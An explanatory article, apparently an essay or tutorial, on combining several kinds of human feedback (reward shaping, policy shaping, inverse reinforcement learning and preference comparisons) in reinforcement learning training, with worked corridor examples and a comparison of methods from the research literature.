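# Combining several kinds of human feedback in one training pipeline

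## Four ways people's feedback enters training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In the textbook setting, a designer writes code that computes the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write that code well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic. People can usually recognise good behaviour in such cases and can sometimes demonstrate it, so researchers have looked for ways to train systems on what people approve of, demonstrate or prefer.

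Reward shaping turns a person's guidance into extra reward. Policy shaping treats the guidance as evidence about which action is right. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain a demonstration, and learning from comparisons infers a reward that would explain judgements that one behaviour is better than another. A single system can use several of these methods. For example, developers of chat assistants commonly train them in three stages that draw on both demonstrations and comparisons.

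### A corridor with a reward at the end

A learner starts on square 0 of a corridor of three squares, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with a goal just beyond square 2. The square it stands on is its *state*, and in every state it has two *actions*, left and right. (Moving left from square 0 leaves it where it is.) Entering the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode; every other move gives none. This is a *task reward*, meaning that it comes from the environment or a programmed check rather than from people. A *policy* is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which the learner picks an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin".

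The discount, γ, makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards over an episode. Three moves right from square 0 earn 0, 0 and 10, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The best return from square 1 is 9, and from square 2 it is 10.

The *action value*, or Q-value, is the return expected after taking a given action in a given state. It depends on what the learner does afterwards; here, assume that it does the best it can. Going right from square 1 is then worth 9. Going left from square 1 puts the learner on square 0, where the best return is 8.1, and one step of discounting brings that down to 7.29. The same arithmetic fills in the other squares:

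| Square | Q of going left | Q of going right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 7.29 | 9.00 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 10.00 | 1.90 |

This table contains everything the learner has to learn, and at the start it knows none of it. If it chooses each move by tossing a coin, it takes 12 moves on average to reach the goal and see its first reward. In a corridor of a hundred squares, the average is 10,100. Until then, the learner has no evidence that any action is better than another, so a person watching could help.

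### Adding to the reward

The most direct way to help the learner is to give it extra reward along the way. Reward shaping replaces the task reward R with R + F, where F is an extra reward meant to guide learning, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the total. The learner may end up pursuing the extra reward instead of the task. For example, a careless bonus for progress can teach it to walk in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

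Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe in this respect. Their answer has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the learner leaves and s′ the state it enters. Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number, with zero for states that end the episode. A term of this form leaves the best policy as it was. They also showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, nothing else is safe in general: any other addition may make a worse policy come out best, unless one assumes more about the environment. Potentials based on distance to the goal, they reported, can cut learning time substantially.

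Suppose a person rates squares 0, 1 and 2 of the corridor by how promising they look, giving them potentials of 1, 2 and 3. Moving from square 0 to square 1 now gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and moving on to square 2 gives 0.7. Stepping back from square 1 to square 0 gives −1.1. The learner therefore gets a useful reward on its first move. The reward for entering the goal falls from 10 to 7, because the potential drops from 3 to zero there. At square 1, the action values fall from 9 for moving right and 7.29 for moving left to 7 and 5.29. Both drop by 2, the potential of the square, so the gap is still 1.71 and moving right is still better.

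Trainers seldom provide a potential. They say "yes, that's right" or press a button, and somebody has to turn that signal into a number. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) points out that no principle determines the number. When Griffith and colleagues tuned a reward-shaping learner on two small video games, they tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points for each approving signal and settled on 100 for Pac-Man and 1 for Frogger. They add that patchy or sometimes mistaken feedback breaks the potential-based condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed, whereas human feedback shifts during training. The theorem therefore does not automatically apply to a stream of button presses.

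### Changing the choice of action

One way to avoid the conversion problem is to stop treating approval as a reward. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework that uses no task reward. It fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how strongly the trainer would approve of action a in state s, and the learner takes the action with the highest prediction. Each button press moves the prediction towards the value of that press. When the trainer gives no signal, the prediction doesn't change, since the trainer may have looked away or left because they were satisfied.

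TAMER does not add up future approval either. A trainer who presses "good" has already thought about where the move leads, Knox and Stone argue, so the press is a label on the move itself, and the system need not work out which of a hundred earlier moves earned it. One "good" for going right at square 1 raises Ĥ(1, right), and that alone can settle what the learner does there next time. (The word "shaping" in their title comes from animal training, where it means rewarding better and better approximations of the target behaviour. Most writers on reinforcement learning keep it for the narrower practice of adding extra reward to the task reward, which TAMER deliberately avoids.)

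Griffith and colleagues wanted to keep the task reward and still read the feedback as a statement about actions. In policy shaping, as they named it, the person gives a "right" or "wrong" label to an action the learner has just taken. The system holds two opinions about what to do, one drawn from its own experience of the task reward and one from the labels, and multiplies them:

π(a | s) ∝ π_R(a | s) × π_F(a | s)

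Here π is a policy, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. π_R comes from the task reward and π_F from the feedback. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be rescaled to give probabilities that add up to one. Multiplying is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence if they are independent given the truth.

To get π_F, Griffith and colleagues assume that each label is correct with a fixed probability C. Suppose C = 0.8 and a learner on square 1, after some bad luck, goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. A person has labelled going right as correct once. Based on that label alone, π_F gives right a probability of 0.8 and left 0.2. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for right and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for left. After rescaling, the learner goes right with probability 0.73, though the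 reward hasn't changed.

C replaces the arbitrary bonus with a meaningful quantity, the person's reliability, which one could hope to estimate. Griffith and colleagues tested their algorithm, Advise, with a simulated teacher whose error rate they could set. Their results therefore show more about how Advise handles noisy labels than about how it handles feedback from real people, who may well make errors that a single number can't describe.

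### Working back from a demonstration

The kinds of feedback described so far require the learner to act first and the person to react. A person can also demonstrate the task by walking the corridor, moving right once from each of three squares. The system could copy these moves, but inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward the person was pursuing. The system can then use that reward to work out a new policy when the environment changes, which it can't do by copying a list of moves.

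Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for the problem and encountered its central difficulty, which they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. They chose among the candidates with a heuristic, preferring a reward under which the demonstrated policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible.

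Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability for each candidate. For this one needs the *likelihood*, the probability that a person would have produced this demonstration if a particular reward R were the true one. They assumed that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

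The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in the state, and Q is the action value under the candidate reward R. The number β, the *rationality coefficient*, measures how reliably the person's choices follow the reward. The person picks at random when β = 0 and becomes nearly certain to pick the best action as β grows. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its separate steps.

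With β = 1, the gaps in the table above give the three moves to the right probabilities of 0.69, 0.85 and 0.87, whose product is 0.51. If nothing in the corridor had any reward, each move would have a probability of 0.5 and the product would be 0.125. The demonstration is therefore about four times as likely if the goal has a reward than if nothing does.

But if the reward at the goal is 20 instead of 10, the gaps between action values double and the likelihood rises to 0.79, higher than for the true reward. The formula contains β and the reward only as a product, so a flawless demonstration fits a larger reward and a more careful person equally well, and the likelihood keeps rising as either increases. This is one reason Ramachandran and Amir multiply the likelihood by a prior, which gives each reward function a probability before any evidence is seen. A prior can encode the belief that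 most states carry almost no reward, for example. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every candidate reward needs its own table of action values.

People don't really behave this way. The exponential formula is a convenience, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists alternatives, including a model in which the expert behaves perfectly apart from occasional lapses, and models of outright irrationality. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the exponential model as one of the most common models of behaviour in the field, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds its likelihood on it.

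### Working back from a comparison

Some tasks are easier to judge than to demonstrate. Few people could steer a robot with dozens of joints through a backflip, but most could say which of two attempts looked more like one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons as the only source of information about the goal. Its system runs three processes at the same time. The policy acts and produces recordings of its behaviour. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equal, or that they cannot be compared. A neural network called the *reward model* is fitted to those answers, and the policy trains on its output as though it were the task reward.

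The fitting uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for scoring things from paired contests. If r̂(A) is the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to the steps of clip A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r̂(A)) / (exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B)))

In the corridor example, suppose clip A shows the learner moving from square 0 to 1 to 2, and clip B shows it moving from square 1 back to 0 and then bumping into the end wall. Partway through training, the reward model gives A a total of 1.5 and B a total of 0.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 4.48 / 6.13, or about 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, as with chess ratings. The penalty for this prediction is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if they choose B. The larger penalty would lead training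 to change the network's scores much more. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

This is the exponential-choice formula again, with the person choosing between two clips rather than the demonstrator choosing between two actions. The clip totals replace the action values, and β is absorbed into the scale of r̂. This shared form is important for fitting one reward to both kinds of evidence.

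The model makes the questionable assumption that only the reward inside each clip matters, not what would have happened next. Neither of the two corridor clips reaches the goal, so both total zero under the task reward and the model predicts a tie, though any sensible person would pick A. Christiano and colleagues saw such ties in Atari games when a program answered in place of a person, using only the game score. They suggest that training on human comparisons might sometimes beat training on the real reward, as it did on a few of their tasks, because human answers can include a sense of progress that the score lacks.

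### What each kind of feedback leaves out

The main reason to combine the four kinds of feedback, rather than use the best one alone, is that each lacks information that another supplies. The task reward in the corridor is exactly right, but the learner almost never receives it. Approval comes immediately and covers the learner's own mistakes, including ones no demonstrator would make, but it is limited by the trainer's judgement. Demonstrations give a correct action at every step. However, Kaufmann and colleagues observe that they require somebody who can perform the task, that they make it hard to surpass that person, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. To make a comparison, a person only has to recognise the better clip, but each comparison shows only which clip that person prefers. If the learner has so far produced nothing but bad behaviour,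 the person can only choose the less bad clip.

The corridor also shows the overlap in a sharper, mathematical form. Recall the potential that rated the squares 1, 2 and 3. It left the gaps between action values unchanged, and the exponential formula depends on nothing but those gaps, so the demonstration has a likelihood of 0.51 with the shaped reward and 0.51 without it. No number of further demonstrations in the corridor could tell the two rewards apart. A comparison can. Under the shaped reward clip A totals 1.5 and clip B totals −1.2, and the Bradley–Terry probability for A is 0.94, against 0.5 under the plain task reward. (Whether a person who picks A is really reporting rewards received, or just noticing that the learner is nearer the goal, is another matter.)

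*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes this general. Each source of data sorts all possible reward functions into groups whose members would generate the same data, and even unlimited data from that source cannot separate the members of a group. A second source helps when it splits groups that the first leaves whole, but the paper adds that the split has to matter for the purpose at hand. In the corridor, the plain and shaped rewards lead to the same best policy, so the extra comparison doesn't help if that policy is all one wants.

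The kinds of feedback require different amounts of a person's time and skill. Knox and Stone told the volunteers who trained their Tetris player to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of training. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues judged several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task. A demonstrator may need to be an expert before starting, as in Knox and Stone's example of flying a simulated helicopter.

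| Method | What the person supplies | What the system learns | Where the feedback enters | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Approval or disapproval converted into a number, or a rating of states (Φ) | The action values for the task, ideally sooner | The reward, as an added term | A button press per judged move, or one round of rating states; someone must also choose the size of the bonus |
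| Policy shaping | A "right" or "wrong" label on an action just taken | The probability that each action is the best one | The choice of action, as a second policy multiplied with the learner's own | One label per judged move, and knowledge of the right move |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations of the task | A reward function that explains the demonstrations | The reward, in place of a task reward | Performing the task, and performing it well |
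| Learning from comparisons | A choice between two recorded behaviours | A reward model that predicts such choices | The reward, in place of a task reward | 3 to 5 seconds per answer, and 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment, for Christiano and colleagues |

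## Checking whether two signals can be combined

Reward shaping, inverse reinforcement learning and learning from comparisons all produce numerical rewards. These can be added into one training signal, but the total is meaningful only if the rewards measure the same thing.

Consider a person who presses "good" when the learner on square 1 steps right. They might mean that the step was worth something in itself, as a reward is. They might mean that it leads somewhere good, which is what an action value measures. They might mean that the learner did better than it usually does, or only that right was the correct choice. A trainer who knew the corridor perfectly would give different answers under each reading:

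| What "good" might report | Step right from square 1 | Step left from square 1 | Where the signal fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 | The reward, as an added term |
| Long-run value | 9 | 7.29 | Alongside other estimates of the action value |
| Improvement on current behaviour | +1.38 | −1.38 | The update that makes an action more or less likely |
| The right action | Yes | No | The choice of action, as in policy shaping |

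The figures for improvement assume a learner that still tosses a coin on every square. Its expected return from square 1 is 5.24, or 6.62 if it steps right first. The difference, 1.38, is the *advantage* of stepping right. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from following the current policy.

Confusing these readings does damage even when the trainer makes no mistakes. Suppose the trainer reports exact long-run values and the designer adds them to the task reward. From square 2, entering the goal now earns 10 + 10 = 20. Turning back and moving between squares 2 and 1 forever earns 8.1, then 9, then 8.1 again, and so on, for a discounted total of 85.3. Each of these values already includes the discounted reward for reaching the goal, so the learner is rewarded for the goal repeatedly without going there.

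### A bonus that makes loops pay

A more modest scheme fails in the same way. Pay the learner a bonus w for each step right and nothing for a step left. Going straight to the goal from square 0 then earns

w(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 8.1 = 2.71w + 8.1

The learner could also walk to square 2, step back to square 1, step right again, and carry on like this for ever. It collects w on its first two moves and on every second move after that:

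w(1 + 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) = 5.74w

Looping earns more than reaching the goal once w exceeds about 2.68. At w = 3, looping earns 17.2 and reaching the goal earns 16.2. Every "good" was correct, since moving right is best on every square, yet the best policy under the new reward never finishes the task. A smaller bonus is safer, but how small it must be depends on the discount. With γ at 0.99 instead of 0.9, looping earns more once w exceeds 0.21.

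Potential-based shaping does not have this problem, and the proof is short. Write out the discounted sum of the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode has ended, Φ(s_T) is zero by definition. If it never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, provided the potentials are bounded. In both cases the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so adding it to every policy's return doesn't change which policy is best.

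If the three squares have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, the shaping reward for the direct route is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 3 = −1. Moving back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever also gives −1.

Loops can earn shaping reward, but no more than the alternative. Bahrpeyma points out that the result is therefore not quite "loops earn no shaping reward", as people sometimes put it. Let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal, which gives −3, −2 and −1. A round trip from square 1 to square 2 and back now earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38. Repeating it for ever earns 2, the same shaping reward as the direct route from square 1.

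The condition about the end of the episode is easy to break by accident. Someone asked to rate the squares 1, 2 and 3 would naturally give the goal a 4. That leaves an extra γᵀ × 4 at the end of the sum, which raises the effective reward for entering the goal from 10 to 13.6. This does no harm when there is only one goal, but with two exits it could bias the learner towards the one the rater liked. Bahrpeyma adds that a learned potential won't satisfy the condition unless the designer imposes it.

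A potential may also change during training, as it would if it came from a person's ratings. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the cancellation still works if the extra reward is γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), so that the same version of the potential is used on arriving in a state and on leaving it. According to Bahrpeyma, two ordinary engineering practices violate this condition. One is fading the guidance out by multiplying the whole shaping term by a shrinking weight; each potential has to be multiplied by its own value of the weight instead. The other is replaying stored experience with a current potential for the state being entered and an outdated one for the state being left.

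The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but not that it speeds up learning. For a learner that keeps its action values in a table, Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of zero, at least under the usual rules for picking actions. The person's ratings then act as a first guess that experience gradually overwrites, and a bad one can slow learning.

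### Why approval does not fit the formula

A trainer's button presses have the potential-based form only if some rating of the squares reproduces all of them. For the scheme that gave w for steps right and nothing for steps left, ratings of −5.26w and −4.74w reproduce the feedback for moves between squares 1 and 2. But with those ratings, the last step must earn 4.74w. A trainer whose ordinary "good" is worth 3 would therefore have to give a "good" worth 14.2 for the step into the goal. Real trainers don't calculate their feedback this way, and they would have to do so for every loop in the environment.

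People also change their standards as the learner improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) tested this with online volunteers who trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. The experimenters told each volunteer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. After each step, the volunteer moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). In the first two episodes, bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour, and good dogs took the best route. In the third, every dog took the detour.

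The first step of that third episode was therefore identical for everyone. Volunteers gave that step an average of 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good. A fixed reward for the step could not be positive for one group and negative for the other two.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback is better interpreted as an advantage, and based their algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this interpretation. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the advantage of each action they take and make the action more likely if the estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative. COACH uses the person's feedback in place of this estimate. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which small changes cannot improve.

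This reading explains some sensible habits of trainers. As the corridor learner learns to step right every time, the advantage of stepping right from square 1 falls from 1.38 to zero, so a good trainer gradually stops praising it. An advantage of zero means only that nothing needs to change, but a system that treats praise as reward records less and less reward for its best behaviour. A trainer can likewise praise a second-best action while the learner is doing something worse, then criticise the same action once the learner has found the best one.

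The dog experiment supports the claim that feedback depends on current behaviour more firmly than it supports the exact formula. The alright dogs behaved as they had before, so the advantage of their step was zero, yet the volunteers still marked it down by 18 points. They were at least as harsh as the volunteers whose good dog had got worse, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Some volunteers may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve.

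Bahrpeyma's classification of August 2026 addresses where to put such a signal, and sorts methods by what they do to the task reward. Some methods add to it. Others replace it, as TAMER and reward models fitted to comparisons do. A third group moves it around, either by spreading one episode's reward over its steps or by rescoring a failed attempt as though its outcome had been the goal. The rest, including policy shaping and COACH, leave the reward alone and act on the choice of action or on the policy update.

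The cancellation proof applies directly only to methods that add a term to the reward. Bahrpeyma counts 21 entries for methods that do this and revise the term during training, and none uses live feedback from a trainer. He chose the entries himself without a systematic search, so the gap may partly reflect his choices, but we would also expect it if approval fits badly into a sum of rewards.

### Do comparisons measure reward or regret?

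A similar dispute concerns comparisons. The standard model assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. They compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash but has not yet touched anything. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The standard model predicts that people prefer the first clip, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far.

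Their alternative uses *regret*. The regret of a step is the best action value available in that state minus the value of the action taken, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. For the corridor, the step regrets are the gaps in the first table. Clip A, which moves from square 0 to 1 to 2, contains only best moves and has a regret of zero. Clip B, which moves from square 1 back to 0 and then into the wall, has a regret of 1.71 + 0.81 = 2.52. The same exponential formula, with regret in place of reward and the sign reversed, gives clip A a 0.93 probability of being preferred, whereas summed task reward predicted a tie.

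The regret model also has odd consequences. Clip A and a clip that goes from square 1 to square 2 and into the goal both consist of perfect moves, so the model predicts a tie. But only the second clip finishes the task, and many people would surely pick it. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which Knox and colleagues concede will be less true where people lack expertise.

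The evidence comes from volunteers who learned a delivery task on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards expressed as dollars. The 50 who showed that they understood the task provided 1,812 comparisons. Each model was scored by its average penalty for the answers people gave, using the same logarithmic penalty used to fit a reward model. Guessing scores 0.69, summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These scores mean that the regret model typically gave people's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. Regret did better, but both models predicted these people's choices poorly. When policies were trained on the comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often with small samples, and both models always reached it with large ones.

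If people do judge by regret, a system that assumes summed reward ends up with something other than a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that it learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*, A*, which is the advantage measured against the best policy, or regret with a minus sign. They find that using it in place of the reward is surprisingly harmless, and the reason is the potential-based formula. Writing V*(s) for the best return available from state s, and leaving chance out of it,

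A*(s, a) = R + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

This is the task reward plus a shaping term with V* as the potential. The shaping term doesn't change which policies are best, and it makes them very easy to find because the best action in every state now has the highest immediate reward.

The same algebra shows what happens when a designer adds the signal to a task reward instead of substituting it. Adding k times the optimal advantage gives

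R + kA* = (1 + k)R + k[γV*(s′) − V*(s)]

which is the task reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus a potential term. The best policy is again unchanged. But this requires the person and the programmed reward to be after the same thing. If the person is judging regret with respect to a different reward H, the sum becomes R + kH plus a potential term, and the learner will pursue that mixture.

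It also requires an accurate A*, and comparisons between clips of equal length cannot detect a constant error. If a constant c is added to the learned value of every step, both clips' totals rise by the same amount and the comparison comes out the same. In the corridor, if the exact optimal advantage plus c is added to the task reward (k = 1), walking straight to the goal earns 8.1 + 2.71c and wandering forever earns 10c − 8.1. The learner therefore earns more by never finishing once c exceeds 2.22. If the learned function replaces the task reward, that threshold falls to 1.11.

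In the 2023 experiments, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials on small grid worlds, using simulated comparisons that followed the regret model exactly. They compared training a policy with the learned function as its reward to picking the action that the function scores highest. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 trials. In 73 of those, one could predict which did better by checking whether any loop had a positive total reward and whether the best policy for the true task ever finishes.

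Their partial remedy is to let clips run past the end of an episode, with zero reward for each step after it, which gives the learned scale a fixed point. This moved the highest value in each state closer to zero, where it should be, but not all the way. Directly picking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, because adding the same constant to every action's score does not change which one is highest.

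### What unlimited data would leave open

Suppose each signal measures what the designer thinks it measures. One can then ask how far it narrows down the reward. Skalse and colleagues worked this out for unlimited data, on the assumption that β is known. Leaving aside moves that can never come up, their main results are:

| Data | What it leaves undetermined about the reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Everything except which actions are best in the states they visit |
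| Demonstrations that follow the exponential-choice formula | Any potential-based addition, and how an action's average reward divides among its chance outcomes |
| Comparisons of complete episodes, with exponential noise | A potential-based addition, if the potential is equal in all starting states |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with exponential noise | Nothing |
| Comparisons of clips by someone who never makes a mistake | At least the overall scale, and in some environments everything but the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero |

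Under the exponential formula, a judge who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't. People make more mistakes when two clips are close in value, so their error rate measures the size of the difference, whereas a flawless judge reveals only which clip is better. The constant c no longer appears in the table because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between clips of different lengths, even between one step and no steps. A designer who wants to determine c could ask people for some such comparisons.

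According to these results, comparisons of clips with exponential noise determine everything that exponential demonstrations determine, and more. With enough comparisons, adding demonstrations would therefore provide no further information. The practical reasons for using both must be scarce data, the cost of each kind, or imperfect models.

Flawless comparisons and exponential demonstrations, by contrast, do complement each other. Only the comparisons can expose a potential-based addition, because it changes the order of the clips. The scale has to come from the demonstrations, where the frequency of the demonstrator's slips fixes it. Skalse and colleagues caution that, within a single environment, most sources have much the same ambiguities, and they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

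All this assumes that the system correctly models how people produce the data. If it does, each source rules out some candidate rewards but never the true one, so every added source shrinks the list safely. But a wrongly modelled source may rule out the true reward, and adding a correctly modelled source cannot bring it back.

Suppose the corridor's demonstrator has a β of 2 and the system assumes 1. Only the product of β and the reward affects the demonstrations, so the system estimates the goal's reward as 20 instead of 10. Flawless comparisons carry no information about scale, so they can't correct this estimate. The error makes no difference while the learner only has to find the goal, but if a programmed check offers a reward of 15 for another exit equally far away, the learner will still choose the goal when it should choose the other exit.

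The dog trainers' feedback is an example with real data. A system that pooled equal numbers of ratings from the owners of bad and alright dogs, and assumed the step had a fixed value, would estimate that value at about −4. More volunteers would make it more confident in that number, even though it describes neither group. Skalse and colleagues think such modelling assumptions are unlikely ever to hold perfectly, so in practice one has to ask how wrong each model is and whether the error affects the desired behaviour.

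### A short checklist

Before adding two signals together, a designer can check four things.

1. *Do they measure the same quantity?* One can test this by copying the dog experiment: show people the same step from a weak learner and from a strong one. If their ratings differ, the signal is not a reward, and it belongs in the policy update or the choice of action. Ratings saved from early in training will also be out of date later, because they describe an improvement on a policy that the learner no longer follows.

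2. *Are they on the same scale?* A reward fitted to comparisons has no natural unit and may have an arbitrary constant added to every step. When one reward has to fit comparisons and some other objective at once, Knox and colleagues note in their 2022 paper, the comparisons need a β of their own. Otherwise, rescaling the reward to suit the comparisons disturbs the fit to everything else. Sources that differ in reliability will need different weights as well.

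3. *Do they cover the same span of time?* A rating of a whole episode, paid out at every step, counts many times over. A button press arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to, and the robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the press refers to something between 6 and 24 decisions back. COACH shifts the feedback by a fixed delay to compensate. The signals also need a common discount, which the designer may have to choose, since comparisons of single steps contain no information about it under the summed-reward model.

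4. *Do they have the same goal?* If the person and the programmed reward want different things, no conversion of units will help, and the learner will pursue a blend that nobody chose. The designer then has to decide which source should win where they conflict.

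## Adding human guidance to a learner that already has a reward

Sometimes the task reward is right but the learner takes too long to learn from it. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out, and it gets a reward of −1 on every time step until it reaches the top. This reward defines the goal exactly but doesn't show how to reach it, whereas a person can soon see that the car should back up first. The designer wants to use such advice early in training and still finish with the policy that scores best under the task reward.

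Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of doing this. They started from a finished TAMER model of a trainer's approval, Ĥ(s, a). Their learner used SARSA(λ), an algorithm that estimates action values and corrects the estimates after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets the size of the correction. (The λ refers to a way of passing part of each correction back to earlier steps.) Four of the eight ways were largely successful, and Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, gave them names:

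| Method | Formula | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + wĤ(s, a) | The reward that the learner learns from |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + wĤ(s, a), wherever the algorithm uses Q | The choice of action and the correction |
| Action biasing | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + wĤ(s, a), only when choosing an action | The choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability w (at most 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise choose as usual | The choice of action |

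The designer sets the weight w. Suppose the corridor learner is on square 1 and, after some bad luck, values going left at 3 and going right at 2. The trainer approves of going right, so Ĥ is 1 for right and 0 for left. Under action biasing with w at 2, the learner compares 3 for left with 2 + 2 = 4 for right and goes right, but its stored value for going right stays at 2 until experience changes it. Under control sharing with w at 0.5, it goes right at least half the time, whatever its stored values are.

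Under reward shaping, the learner compares its stored values, 3 for left and 2 for right, and goes left. The bonus for going right has no effect here until the learner goes right by chance. The bonus then becomes part of the stored value for going right, and once the bonus ends, the learner needs more experience to unlearn it.

Q augmentation makes the same choice as action biasing, but it also alters the correction. Replacing Q with Q + wĤ inside the square brackets above adds the term

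w[γĤ(s′, a′) − Ĥ(s, a)]

which is a potential-based shaping reward, except that the potential now belongs to a state and an action together. Q augmentation is therefore action biasing and a kind of reward shaping at once.

### The methods that did not help

The other four methods did worse, because of problems a designer could easily run into. One method added Ĥ to the features the learner used to compute its action values, and it consistently did worse than ignoring the trainer. Each action value was a weighted sum of the features, so adjusting the weight on Ĥ after a single step shifted values across the whole task.

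Another method first trained Q to match Ĥ on 100,000 randomly generated examples, which brought a small improvement at best. Another gave the learner an extra action, which was to do whatever the trainer would most approve of, and this helped with one trainer's model but hurt with another's.

The last method set each state's potential to the highest approval available there and rewarded the learner for increases in potential. Of the eight, it had the least influence on learning. The corridor example suggests why. If the trainer says "good" for every step right, all three squares have the same potential, so the learner gets no added reward for moving between them. Knox and Stone concluded that approval mostly indicates which action is better in a given state, not which state is better. They add that their trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about which states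 are better.

The starting values of Q also affected performance. Every reward in mountain car is negative, so a learner that starts with all values at zero overestimates every action, and each action it tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried. That normally encourages exploration, and SARSA(λ) on its own did best with this start. But a guided learner tries the good actions first, so their values drop first, and it then has to take the bad actions to learn that they are overvalued. Nearly every combination did better when the values started at about −120, roughly the score of a decent policy. A designer who adds guidance to a learner that already works may therefore have to retune the learner.

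### Changing the choice or changing the reward

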